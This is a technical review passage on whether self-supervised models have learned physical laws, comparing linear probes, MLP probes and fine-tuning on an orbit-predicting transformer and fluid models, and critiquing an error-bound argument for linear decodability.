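# Linear probes, nonlinear probes and fine-tuning as tests of whether self-supervised models have learned physical laws

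## The question and the methods that try to answer it

A neural network can learn to forecast a physical system from examples alone. Researchers train it on many histories, such as the positions of planets at regular intervals, to predict the next entry. The histories need not contain any values for force or energy. If the forecasts become very accurate, the network may have learned the physical law behind the data, or it may have learned a looser set of regularities that happens to forecast well. In the 17th century, for example, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict positions with great precision. Isaac Newton later found physical laws that explained the ellipses and also applied to problems unrelated to orbits.

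Two research teams have tested the same kind of network for physical laws and reached opposite conclusions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer (the type of network behind large language models) on simulated solar systems until it predicted planetary positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and the forces it gave followed no recognisable law of gravity. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the experiment but fitted a linear map from the network's internal numbers to the force, without changing the trained network. They report that the network had learned the law and that the further training had destroyed it.

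### Training, freezing, probing and fine-tuning

The training in both studies is self-supervised, which means that the correct answer is the next entry in the data. The network receives the positions up to some moment and predicts the next one. An algorithm compares the prediction with the recorded position and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error. Many millions of these adjustments produce a self-supervised model.

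A network computes in layers, each of which turns the list of numbers from the layer before it into a new list. These intermediate numbers are activations, and the vector of activations at a given layer for a given input is the model's representation of that input. The orbit model of Vafa and colleagues has 109 million weights in 12 layers, and each layer produces 768 activations for every entry in the sequence. The activations are unlabeled. One of them might rise and fall with a planet's speed, or the speed might be encoded across hundreds of them or not at all.

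A probe is a way of finding out. The researcher freezes the model, so that its weights stay fixed from then on, runs it on a set of trajectories and stores the activations h. Because the trajectories come from a simulator, the researcher can also calculate the true value s of some physical quantity at each step. A linear probe consists of the matrix W and the offset b that bring

ŝ = Wh + b

as close as possible to s, usually by making the average squared error small. For a force with two components and 768 activations, W has 1,536 entries. If the fitted map also predicts s on data that played no part in the fit, the quantity is linearly decodable. An MLP probe (short for multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network) puts a small nonlinear network in place of W. The one that Internò and colleagues use has a hidden layer of 254 units.

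Before probing was used in physics, researchers developed much of it on language models, to see whether a network trained only to translate or predict words also carried information about grammar. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of that work, Belinkov (2021) points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and the probe's dataset as well as on the model and the model's training data. In Belinkov's example, a probe scores 87.8, which is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the same probe's score on a network with random weights.

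Fine-tuning continues training the model itself on a new task, such as predicting force instead of next position. Full fine-tuning can update every weight, while last-layer fine-tuning can update only those at the end of the model. Sources differ on what "last layer" includes. If it includes only a final linear map, last-layer fine-tuning amounts to training a linear probe on the activations that feed into that map.

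The researcher then tests the fitted probe or model, and the choice of test data matters. If every star in the fitting data has the same mass, a rule that ignores the star's mass will fit that data as well as Newton's law does. The two rules can be distinguished only on a system whose star has a different mass. An out-of-distribution test uses systems like this, with parameters outside the range of the training data. For orbits, Internò and colleagues give star masses, gravitational constants and initial velocities as examples of such parameters. They fit their probes only on data from inside the training range and score them outside it.

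### Scoring a prediction

Three measures of accuracy recur in this literature. In each of them y stands for the true values and ŷ for the predictions.

Pearson correlation, written ρ or r, divides the covariance of y and ŷ by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 whenever the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. R², the coefficient of determination, is

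R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the mean of the true values. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Worse guesses go below zero. Mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, averages |y − ŷ| / |y| and expresses the result as a percentage, so lower is better.

If three true forces are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1. But every prediction is twice the true value, so MAPE is 100%. The squared errors add up to 14 and the squared distances of the true forces from their mean add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 14/2 = −6. Some authors use "R²" for the square of the correlation, which would be 1 here. The two definitions agree for a least-squares line on the data used to fit it, but they can differ on new data, including the data in an out-of-distribution test.

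Correlation is still useful if the claim is only that force is *proportional* to some expression, because a constant factor then doesn't matter. MAPE also has a weakness. It divides by the true value, so an error of 0.01 on a force of 0.01 counts as much as an error of 10 on a force of 10. Gravity falls by a factor of 100 when the distance grows tenfold, so distant planets can dominate the average. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, note that regression studies have no agreed standard measure, and argue for R². Internò and colleagues report both correlation and MAPE for their probes, and the two need to be read together.

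A high R² can also be less impressive than it looks. The orbit model's R² for predicted positions is above 0.9999, but planets move so little between observations that simply repeating the last position also scores well. Vafa and colleagues list the errors of that crude forecast and of another that always gives the average position of the planet's orbit. With the orbit average as the baseline, repeating the last position has an R² of about 0.998. The transformer's squared error one step ahead is some 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, which is a more informative measure of its skill than its R².

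### From predictions to a formula

Even a successful probe is a matrix of 1,536 numbers, which nobody can read as a law. Both teams therefore use symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numerical predictions. Ordinary regression adjusts the constants in a formula whose form is fixed in advance. Symbolic regression also searches over the form, as *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) explains. The user supplies the input variables (for gravity, the two masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r), a list of allowed operators such as addition or sine, and often a limit on length. Most programs then start with a random population of formulas, discard the ones that fit badly, and mutate and recombine the rest. A long enough formula can fit any finite set of points, so the search has to balance fit against length.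 A common measure of length counts every operator, variable and constant. By that count, Newton's m₁ × m₂ × 1/(r × r) has length eight, if "one over" is a single operator. The search produces the best-fitting formula at each length, a set known as the Pareto front, and the user needs another rule to choose among them.

Desmond warns that this rule is up to the user, has no rigorous justification and can radically alter the result. The search can also fail to find the right equation. Desmond gave five established programs noise-free points from a bell curve, and only one found the curve, in a needlessly long form. The four that failed included PySR, which both teams used on planetary forces. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes this open-source program.

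The teams also let PySR use different operators. Vafa and colleagues allowed addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentiation and inverse, in formulas up to a length of 20. Internò and colleagues allowed arithmetic, sine and cosine for orbits, but only arithmetic for simulated fluids. PySR can return nested sines only if sine is allowed. A nonsensical formula may therefore come from bad predictions or from a bad search, and telling which requires a control. In Vafa and colleagues' control, the same search found Newton's law in the predictions of a simple model that had access to the true masses and positions.

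### Five methods and two meanings of "invasive"

The table lists the methods in the dispute. Its last row describes the inductive bias probe, the test that Vafa and colleagues propose. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extrapolate in one way when its data would allow several. The "state" in that row is the set of quantities that determine what a system does next. For an orbit, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

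| Method | What the researcher trains | What stays fixed | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A matrix and an offset | The whole model | Accuracy on a chosen quantity, such as force or energy |
| MLP probe | A small nonlinear network | The whole model | Accuracy on a chosen quantity |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | The end of the model | The earlier layers | Accuracy on a chosen quantity |
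| Full fine-tuning | All of the model's weights | Nothing | Accuracy on a chosen quantity |
| Inductive bias probe (as run on orbits) | All of the model's weights, separately on each of many small synthetic datasets | Nothing within a run; every run starts from the same trained model | Whether extrapolations across the datasets follow the postulated state |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because the orbit version of the inductive bias probe consists of many rounds of full fine-tuning, but it does not test whether the model predicts force correctly. Vafa and colleagues ran both tests, and the strange laws of gravity come from the plain fine-tuning on forces. Internò and colleagues call a full fine-tuning run in their comparisons an inductive bias probe, but the figures they report for it are errors and correlations for a physical quantity.

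Internò and colleagues call every method in the table except the linear probe "invasive", a word that covers two largely unrelated problems.

An MLP probe leaves the model frozen, but it can have enough capacity to compute the answer itself. Suppose the model's activations linearly encode a planet's coordinates and the star's mass. Computing the force from these requires dividing by the squared distance, which a linear map cannot do but a small network can learn to approximate. The MLP probe would then output accurate forces even though the model had never computed a force. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish what is encoded in a representation from what can be computed from it, and warn that a good score from a complex probe may show only the latter.

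Such a score can also be read more generously. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports both linear and MLP probe scores for models of several simulated environments. In one environment, a change to the training lowered the linear score for position and raised the MLP score. The paper takes this to mean that the model encoded position better than before but in a more entangled way. The two scores alone don't rule out the other explanation, that the MLP probe did more of the computation needed to recover position.

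Fine-tuning raises a different problem because it changes the model being tested. After training on forces, the same trajectory produces different activations, a change known as representational drift, so the score measures the altered model. A bad score can mean that the original model had not learned the physics or that fine-tuning erased it, and a good score can mean that the model had already learned the physics or that it did so from the new examples. Full fine-tuning therefore has the capacity problem too, on a much larger scale, since it adjusts 109 million weights while the linear probe for a two-component force has about 1,500.

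### What "learned the law" can mean

Much of the disagreement would remain no matter how much the techniques improved, because people who say that a model has learned a law may mean one of three things.

The weakest claim is that the model *encodes* the relevant quantity, meaning that someone can recover the force from its activations. Probes test this directly, but finding the force would not show that the model has learned the law. Over short time steps, a planet's acceleration is roughly proportional to the difference between its successive changes in position, and force is mass times acceleration. A model that predicts the next position well could therefore have something close to the force in its activations without representing an inverse-square rule. So it also matters whether the probe still recovers the force in out-of-distribution tests, and what formula fits its output.

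A stronger claim is that the model *uses* the quantity, so that its forecasts would change if the encoded force changed. A probe cannot establish this. Belinkov observes that researchers train the probe separately from the model, without involving the model's original task. Barez and colleagues add that activations can hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. None of the five methods in the table tests for use, which requires intervening, for instance by removing the information from the activations and checking whether the forecasts change.

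The remaining claim, about *learning*, is that a model given a few examples of a new task extrapolates as a learner who already knew the law would. Vafa and colleagues set out to measure this, by analogy with a scientist who applies a known theory to a small amount of data. They consider it more informative than probing, since different descriptions of the state may all be decodable from the same activations, and a probe cannot show which of them the model relies on. This objection to probing is fair, but fine-tuning has a similar limitation. A model could encode force, and even use it to forecast positions, yet rely on some other feature when fine-tuned on a hundred examples of a new task that both features fit equally well. Poor extrapolation after fine-tuning therefore does not show that the model did not encode force beforehand.

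A linear probe can therefore recover force from a frozen model even if a fine-tuned copy of that model gets force wrong. The two teams' conclusions conflict only where they go beyond the measurements. Internò and colleagues infer from a successful readout that the model contained a correct model of the physics, while Vafa and colleagues infer from poor extrapolation that the model had only piecemeal heuristics.

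## Linear probes on a frozen model

Internò and colleagues call their procedure PhyIP, short for Non-Invasive Physical Probe. They fit and test an ordinary linear probe under strict conditions. They also argue mathematically that a model which predicts well should carry physical quantities in a form that a linear probe can read. The procedure is mostly sound, but the argument has serious gaps and cannot explain why a linear probe should be able to read gravitational force.

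### The procedure, step by step

The researcher first chooses a layer. For the orbit transformer, Internò and colleagues fitted probes layer by layer and chose the tenth of the 12 layers, where the linear probe scored best. They compared the layers on the same 50 out-of-distribution test sets used for the final score. Picking the best of several results tends to inflate the score, since part of the best result's lead is usually luck. Choosing the layer on a separate set of systems would have avoided this problem. They report no such search for the fluid models, where they took activations from the narrowest layer of the U-Nets, which are networks that shrink a grid of values and then expand it again, and from the last block of the Fourier neural operators, which process a grid as a sum of waves.

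Next, the researcher runs the frozen model on a set of trajectories and pairs each activation vector h(t) with s(t + 1), the true value of the physical quantity one step later. The model uses h(t) to forecast the state at t + 1, so if the forecast depends on the quantity, it makes sense to look for the quantity in h(t).

Ridge regression then finds the W and b that minimise

Σ ‖s(t + 1) − Wh(t) − b‖² + α‖W‖²,

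where the sum runs over all the pairs. The last term penalises large weights, and Internò and colleagues set its strength α to 1. Without a penalty, a probe with hundreds of weights can fit accidental patterns, especially when data are scarce. Internò and colleagues had 10,000 orbit sequences for fitting the probe, but only 74 simulations of a supernova, nine of a turbulent gas layer and three of a red supergiant star. Each simulation supplies many time steps, but neighbouring steps are so alike that three simulations hold much less information than the number of steps suggests.

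The trajectories used to fit the probe come from inside the training range, but it is unclear whether the model had already trained on them. The paper's appendix describes them as held out, but according to the main text, they come from the self-supervised training set. The appendix also counts all ten million orbit sequences as training data, which would leave none to hold out. This uncertainty matters less than it would in most probing studies because the final test uses entirely different systems.

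Internò and colleagues use the same W and b for every trajectory and time step, and keep them unchanged in the out-of-distribution test. This requirement is the most demanding part of the procedure. It rules out many accidental fits, but not all, because a feature that only correlates with the force would also pass if the correlation held both inside and outside the training range.

The last step is symbolic regression on the probe's outputs. For orbits, PySR produced seven candidate formulas, and Internò and colleagues chose among them with a score that balances squared error against formula length. They then tested the chosen formula by itself on the out-of-distribution systems. Finding a recognisable law at this stage adds little independent evidence, because ridge regression fitted the probe to the true forces. Wherever that fit succeeded, the outputs resemble the true forces, so a formula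 for them will tend to resemble Newton's law.

### Reading a total from a grid

In the fluid simulations, the target is the total internal energy of the gas, a single number at each time step, but the model's activations form a grid with a separate vector in every cell. A probe could give each activation in each cell its own weight, but it would need a very large number of weights. For the four input fields of the turbulent-layer simulation, each with 128 × 128 cells, it would need 65,536.

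Internò and colleagues use a 1×1 convolution instead, which applies the same weights w to the vector in every cell. ("1×1" means that the map takes in one cell at a time.) The result is an estimate of the energy density in each cell, and the probe adds these up:

Ê = Σ (w · h_ij + b) ΔV,

where h_ij is the activation vector in cell (i, j) and ΔV is the volume of a cell. This design suits the physics, since the total energy really is a sum of local contributions and the same law holds everywhere in the gas. It also keeps the probe small. A weighted sum of sums is the same in either order, so the probe's output depends only on the total of each activation over the grid, and the probe cannot exploit the position of anything.

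The probe is local only in that it reads the activations of one cell at a time. In the narrow layer of a U-Net, those activations depend on a wide region of the input, so w · h_ij may depend on gas far from cell (i, j).

For the turbulent layer, the energy density is 1.5 times the pressure by the ideal gas law, and pressure is one of the model's inputs. A linear probe can therefore decode the energy density if the network carries the pressure through to the probed layer. Gravitational force is much harder to decode linearly, because the network has to compute the inverse square of distance from positions before the probe.

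### Why the matrix stays the same at every step

Internò and colleagues also fit a time-dependent probe, with a separate matrix W_t for each time step. It beats the fixed probe on orbits and on all three fluid simulations, but they use it only as a comparison. As a planet moves around its star, the direction in which the force on it changes fastest rotates with it. A time-dependent probe could follow this rotation, and part of the physics would then be in the probe's sequence of matrices instead of in the model's activations.

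A probe with its own offset b_t at every step could score well without using the model's features. In a gas that steadily loses energy, for example, it could set all of its other weights to zero, output the average energy at each step, and still do well on a new simulation that cools at a similar rate.

For orbits, Internò and colleagues attribute the time-dependent probe's advantage to its adapting to the local behaviour of the force. This explanation is doubtful because Vafa and colleagues, whose experiment they replicate, draw each solar system's initial conditions at random, so at any step the planets of different systems are at very different distances and angles. Each W_t must therefore fit nearly the same variety of distances and angles as the fixed W. The advantage may instead come from the much larger number of weights, or from activations that differ from step to step for reasons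 unrelated to force.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers expected linear probes to work before they used them in physics. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode meaningful features as directions in activation space, so moving along one direction changes one feature. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, trace the idea to a 1973 model of analogical reasoning by the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson. Internò and colleagues cite a 2007 paper on vision by the neuroscientists James DiCarlo and David Cox. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used linear classifiers to study the intermediate layers of networks in 2016, and Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch examined the hypothesis in large language models in 2023.

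Also in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found linear representations of the board in a network trained on moves of the game Othello. Vafa and colleagues point out that the probe's success depends on whether the researcher describes the squares by colour or relative to whose turn it is. The two descriptions contain the same information. The same problem arises in physics, since a network could encode the logarithm of force linearly and force itself only nonlinearly, or the reverse. A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose an unsuitable form of the quantity.

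Internò and colleagues note that few researchers have examined the hypothesis in models of physical systems. They propose that linear encoding emerges when such a model learns to predict well, and they offer a derivation to support this.

### The error bound

The derivation assumes that the model forecasts by adding a change to the current state:

x̂(t + 1) = x(t) + g(h(t)).

Here x is the state of the system, and the decoder g is the part of the network after the probed layer. A further assumption is that g(0) = 0, so activations of zero produce no change. This kind of forecast resembles Euler's method, the simplest way to simulate a physical system. Euler's method multiplies the state's rate of change by the length of the time step and adds the result to the current state.

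If the forecasts are accurate, g(h) must be close to the true change Δx. If g is also roughly linear, then Δx is roughly a linear function of the activations. A small change in the state changes the physical quantity s roughly in proportion, so a fixed linear probe should be able to roughly predict Δs = s(t + 1) − s(t) from the activations, but only if the proportion is similar in every state. For gravity, the proportion varies greatly. Moving a planet outward by a given distance weakens the force far more near the star than at the edge of the system.

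Internò and colleagues measure this variation with a constant K, which they call curvature. Let Φ be the function that gives the quantity from the state, so that s = Φ(x), and let ∇Φ be its gradient, the rate at which s changes with each component of x. Then K is the smallest number for which

‖∇Φ(x_a) − ∇Φ(x_b)‖ ≤ K‖x_a − x_b‖

for every pair of states x_a and x_b. If Φ depends on a single variable, K is the largest size of its second derivative. It is zero for any linear quantity, including momentum as a function of velocity and the energy of the turbulent gas layer as a function of pressure.

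The bound is

E‖W\*h − Δs‖² ≤ C₁ε + C₂K² Var(x) + O(Δt⁴),

where E is an average over states, W\* is a fixed linear probe, ε is the model's average squared prediction error, Var(x) is the spread of the states, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The final term covers errors that shrink with the fourth power of the time step Δt. The derivation in the paper's Appendix B has four steps:

1. Approximate the physics by a straight line around the current state, so that Δs = ∇Φ(x)ᵀΔx + R. The remainder R is at most ½K‖Δx‖².
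2. Approximate the decoder by a straight line around zero, so that g(h) ≈ Jh for a fixed matrix J, and take the average of ‖Jh − Δx‖² to be about ε.
3. Choose the probe W\* = μᵀJ, where μ is the average of ∇Φ over all states.
4. Split the probe's error into (μ − ∇Φ)ᵀJh, ∇Φᵀ(Jh − Δx) and −R, and bound each part.

The part with μ − ∇Φ comes from using one matrix everywhere. The variance of the gradient is at most K² Var(x), and multiplying it by the largest squared step gives the curvature term. The part with Jh − Δx is at most the largest squared gradient times ε, which gives the prediction-error term, and R² gives the time-step term. Since (a + b + c)² ≤ 3(a² + b² + c²), adding the three introduces a factor of 3. The best possible linear probe has an error no larger than that of W\*, so the bound applies to it too.

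### Where the derivation falls short

The bound limits the error on the change Δs, but PhyIP fits the value s(t + 1). The paper is inconsistent on this point, describing Δs as the target just before defining the target as the value at the next step. A small error on Δs does not guarantee a small error on s(t + 1). For example, the force on a planet in a circular orbit has constant magnitude, so a probe that always outputs zero predicts the change in magnitude perfectly without containing any information about the force. To obtain s(t + 1), the probe would also have to recover s(t) from the activations. The assumed form of the forecast gives no reason to expect that, because it adds x(t) separately and needs only the change from h(t).

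Step 2 also drops a term. Accurate forecasts make g(h) close to Δx, but they do not make Jh close to Δx unless the decoder is nearly linear. Suppose a decoder has a single activation and g(h) = h³. If h is the cube root of Δx, the model predicts perfectly and ε is zero. But the slope of h³ at zero is zero, so J = 0 and Jh is zero whatever the change. A correct bound needs another term for the decoder's nonlinearity, which better prediction does not shrink. Real decoders are far from linear. In the orbit model, at least two full transformer layers follow the layer that Internò and colleagues probe. In a U-Net, half of the network follows the narrow layer, and other connections bypass it, so the forecast does not depend on h alone.

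The orbit model does not match the assumed setting either. Vafa and colleagues tried training it on continuous coordinates with squared error, but found that it worked better with each coordinate divided into 7,000 bins. Their transformer outputs probabilities for the bins instead of adding a displacement to the last position, and its training minimises cross-entropy, a measure of how little probability it gave to the correct bin. Internò and colleagues appeal to the likeness between Euler's method and networks that add an update to their activations at each layer, as transformers do, but these updates are not steps in time, as Euler's are. The derivation also requires the current state to determine the next one, and a list of positions leaves out the velocities and masses. Internò and colleagues state that the residual form holds for the fluid models.

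The bound also does not limit the probe's error in an out-of-distribution test, because the average gradient μ, the variance and the prediction error all refer to a single distribution of states. If the researcher fits the probe on one range of systems and tests it on another, μ may be wrong for the new range.

Even a correct bound would support inference in only one direction. A large upper bound on the probe's error allows a large error but doesn't require one. A model could forecast a gas very badly and still pass the current pressure through its layers, where a linear probe would find it. Internò and colleagues nevertheless say that the probe fails when the model predicts badly, and they treat the probe as a diagnostic on that basis.

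### What the bound gives for gravity

Internò and colleagues do not calculate K for gravity, so the figures here come from a separate calculation. It uses masses and a gravitational constant of 1, so the force is 1/r². The distance r ranges evenly from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Vafa and colleagues draw the sizes of their simulated orbits from this range.

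The gradient of 1/r² is −2/r³ and its second derivative is 6/r⁴. The second derivative is largest at the inner edge, r = 0.3, so K = 6/0.3⁴ ≈ 741. At the outer edge it is about 0.000002. The variance of r is 41.7²/12 ≈ 145, so the upper bound on the variance of the gradient, K² Var(r), is about 80 million. The actual variance is about 7.8. The bound is about ten million times too large because it uses the second derivative at r = 0.3 for the whole solar system.

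Suppose r never changes by more than 0.01 in one step. The curvature term is then 3 × 0.01² × 80 million, or about 24,000. A probe that ignored its input and always predicted no change in force would have a squared error of at most 0.5, so the bound allows squared errors tens of thousands of times larger than that probe's.

The argument would still fail with the true variance in place of K² Var(r), because W\* is itself a poor probe for gravity. The average squared gradient is about 7.9, and the average gradient accounts for less than 1% of that, so W\* hardly improves on predicting no change. W\* does even worse when the planet's two coordinates replace its distance. If positions are equally likely in every direction from the star, the gradients of the force's magnitude on opposite sides cancel, so their average is exactly zero, and so is W\*. For the force vector, the average is not zero,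 but on a circular orbit W\* predicts a change in the opposite direction to the true one.

K is larger for real orbits because the range of 0.3 to 42 refers to the semi-major axis (half the longest diameter of the ellipse), and a planet on an elongated orbit comes closer to its star than this distance. With a semi-major axis of 0.3 and an eccentricity of 0.5, the closest distance is 0.15, where the second derivative is nearly 12,000.

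A linear probe may still succeed on gravity. K measures how nonlinear the force is as a function of the *input*, and the network may have computed the nonlinear transformation before the probed layer. Internò and colleagues likewise interpret a successful probe as evidence that the model has turned nonlinear dynamics into a linear representation. But the bound gives no reason to expect this success, so the evidence for it has to be experimental.

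### When prediction guarantees recovery

A more careful body of theory studies identifiability, meaning the conditions under which observations determine the hidden variables behind them. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Ontic state recovery through prediction*, ask when a representation that supports accurate prediction must also contain the state of the system. They define a state as the complete set of answers to a specified set of possible measurements. Let L be the smallest worst-case error with which any predictor can forecast certain target measurements from the representation, and let R be the smallest worst-case error with which any decoder can recover the whole state. They prove that

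L ≤ R ≤ ω(2L),

where ω(r) is the largest possible difference between two states whose target measurements differ by at most r. Perfect prediction therefore guarantees recovery if no two states share the same target measurements. If the targets depend on only one coordinate of the state, a model can predict them perfectly and lose all the others. The decoder can be any function at all, so even a guarantee of recovery is no guarantee that a linear probe will succeed.

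Zhang and colleagues also show that no representation can recover a distinction that is missing from its input. This matters for orbits because a planet's acceleration does not depend on its own mass. The simulations of Vafa and colleagues leave out the pull between planets, and the star hardly moves, so two systems that differ only in a planet's mass produce almost the same sequence of positions. The force on the planet, however, is proportional to its mass, which varies by a factor of up to 10,000, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, can recover that mass from the activations if the positions don't contain it. Vafa and colleagues avoid the problem for force vectors by scaling them so that the largest in each sequence has length 1. For force magnitudes, they keep the mass but add two labelled observations from every test system to the fine-tuning data. A probe on a frozen model has no labelled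 observations from a new system, so it can recover the force at best up to an unknown factor for each planet, unless its targets leave out the planet's mass.

Klindt and colleagues do obtain a guarantee of *linear* recovery, for a training method called LeJEPA. (David Klindt also co-wrote the PhyIP paper.) A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns by comparing representations instead of predicting raw data. LeJEPA trains a network to give similar representations to related observations, such as two nearby frames of a video, while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions). Without the Gaussian requirement, the network could give every observation the same representation.

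The theorem supposes that N hidden variables z generate the observations through an unknown and possibly very nonlinear process. The variables are independent, and their distribution is Gaussian and does not change over time. At each step they move according to

z′ = az + √(1 − a²) η,

where a is a number between 0 and 1 and η is fresh Gaussian noise. Under these conditions, a representation with N dimensions reaches the lowest possible training loss only if it equals Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. A linear probe can then recover every hidden variable exactly. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof language Lean, apart from standard background results.

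The proof splits any function of z into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts. From one step to the next, the linear part has correlation a, the quadratic part a² and the cubic part a³. If a is 0.9, the quadratic and cubic correlations are 0.81 and 0.729. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes successive representations less alike, and training that rewards similarity removes it.

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, an unchanging distribution and added noise, only the Gaussian one has this guarantee. They connect the reason to slow feature analysis, a 2002 method that looks for the functions of a signal that change most slowly. In a non-Gaussian world of this kind, the slowest function of a hidden variable always rises or always falls with it, but not linearly.

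If training stops a little short of the optimum, the guarantee weakens gradually. The squared error of recovery is at most D + (e + D)², where e measures how far the representation's covariance is from the ideal and D = δ/(2a(1 − a)) for an excess loss of δ. The same excess loss raises this bound much more when successive states are very similar. At a = 0.99, D is about 50 times δ.

Their experiments support both results. With Gaussian variables, R² stayed above 0.999 in up to 2,048 dimensions. They also trained networks on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian process, R² reached 0.95. When the angles came from the arm's movements under a trained controller, recovery was worse and depended heavily on the interval between frames. With frames eight steps apart, a linear map from the representation recovered the two angles with R² of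 0.80 and 0.78. With consecutive frames, the scores were 0.71 and about zero.

Almost none of the theorem's conditions hold for the orbit transformer:

| Condition of the theorem | Orbit transformer and its data |
|---|---|
| Hidden variables are independent | A planet's distance, the size of its orbit and the star's mass together fix its speed |
| Hidden variables are Gaussian | Star masses and orbit sizes are uniform; the logarithms of planet masses are uniform |
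| Every variable receives fresh noise at each step | The motion is deterministic, and the masses never change |
| The representation has as many dimensions as there are hidden variables | 768 activations, and far fewer state variables for each planet |
| Training rewards similar representations with a Gaussian distribution | Training rewards a high probability for the correct next coordinate |

The fluid simulations also break the condition of an unchanging distribution, because gas that loses energy does not return to its earlier states. Some departures from the conditions may be harmless. When Klindt and colleagues added a learned predictor to LeJEPA, which brings it closer to a next-state model, linear recovery stayed at about 0.99. But they have no proof for a nonlinear predictor, which could undo a distortion in the representation, so that training would no longer discourage it.

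Other recent work comes closer to ordinary forecasting. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) trains a network to predict the representations of a simulated system with Gaussian noise. It recovers the system's position linearly, with an R² of 0.94. When the predictor is nonlinear, the method identifies the system itself only approximately. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) extends the theory to systems that respond to actions, but again assumes linear dynamics and Gaussian noise.

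Even if all the conditions held, the LeJEPA theorem would not predict PhyIP's success with gravity. It guarantees only that a linear probe can recover the hidden variables themselves, and force is a nonlinear function of position. If the distance r is uniformly distributed between 0.3 and 42, the best linear fit in r explains only about 6% of the variance of 1/r². A linear probe for force would therefore fail on a representation that was just a rotated copy of the distances and velocities.

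## Nonlinear probes on a frozen model

A linear probe can fail even when the model encodes the quantity, so researchers often fit an MLP probe as well. An MLP probe's success is harder to interpret, because the probe may have computed the quantity itself.

### Reading a force or computing it

An MLP probe with one hidden layer computes

ŝ = v · ReLU(Ah + c) + d,

where ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Each hidden unit is a ramp: its output is zero on one side of a boundary in activation space and rises steadily on the other. The probe's output is a weighted sum of these ramps. No formula gives the best weights, so the researcher finds them by repeated small adjustments, as in ordinary network training, except that the adjustments stop at the probe and never reach the model. With the 254 hidden units that Internò and colleagues use, a probe on the orbit model's 768 activations has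 about 196,000 weights for a single output. A linear probe has 769.

Suppose a layer's activations contain only a planet's coordinates x and y, with the star at the origin, and the target is the force, 1/r², where r² = x² + y². A linear probe outputs ax + by + c, whose graph is a plane. The force peaks at the star and falls off equally in all directions. If planets are equally likely in every direction, tilting the plane doesn't help, so the best linear probe outputs the average force everywhere and its R² is zero.

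An MLP probe can do much better. Sixteen hidden units can have ramps that start at the star and rise in 16 evenly spaced directions. At any point their outputs add up to 5.09r, to within 1.3%, so the probe has computed the distance. If the ramps start some way out from the star instead, their sum is zero near the star and grows with r further out. A weighted sum of 15 such sets with different starting distances, 240 units in all, can roughly follow a curve in r, including 1/r².

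The probe could score just as well on a model that had computed the force and stored it in some nonlinear code.

An out-of-distribution test helps somewhat. A probe that computed the force from coordinates should go wrong at distances far outside the fitting data, where a sum of ramps continues in straight lines while 1/r² flattens out. Testing new star masses at familiar distances is weaker, because the probe has already fitted that part of the curve.

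### Control tasks

Researchers who study language models met this problem earlier. A probe trained to read a word's part of speech from the model's representation of the word can do well by memorising that "walk" is a verb, even if the representation contains no grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the method. The researcher gives each distinct word a random tag and uses that tag wherever the word occurs, so "walk" might always be labelled an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

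Hewitt and Liang applied the method to ELMo, an early language model, with one task on parts of speech and another on the grammatical links between words. MLP probes with popular settings had very low selectivity, while linear probes had relatively high selectivity. Shrinking the MLP probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity and barely changed its accuracy on the real task, so most of its capacity was unnecessary.

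Selectivity can mislead, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 94.28% on real parts of speech and 74.48% on random ones, a selectivity of 19.80 points. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a random task is due only to the probe. If it were, the probe should do equally well on any representation. A representation that clearly marks which word is present makes random tags easier to memorise, so part of the score on them may be due to the model.

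Control tasks also don't transfer directly to physics. Words recur, so each can be given a consistent random label, but a planet almost never returns to exactly the same state. In the coordinates example, the probe learns a smooth function, so memorising isn't the main danger either. A closer equivalent would be to probe for an invented force, such as one proportional to 1/r³. If an MLP probe recovers the invented force as accurately as the real one, its success with the real one is weak evidence about what the model has learned. Internò and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang when they warn about high-capacity probes, but they report no control of this kind.

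### The case for the best-performing probe

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that learns the task and a probe that reveals what the representation contains. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount by which the activations h reduce uncertainty about the quantity s:

I(s; h) = U(s) − U(s | h).

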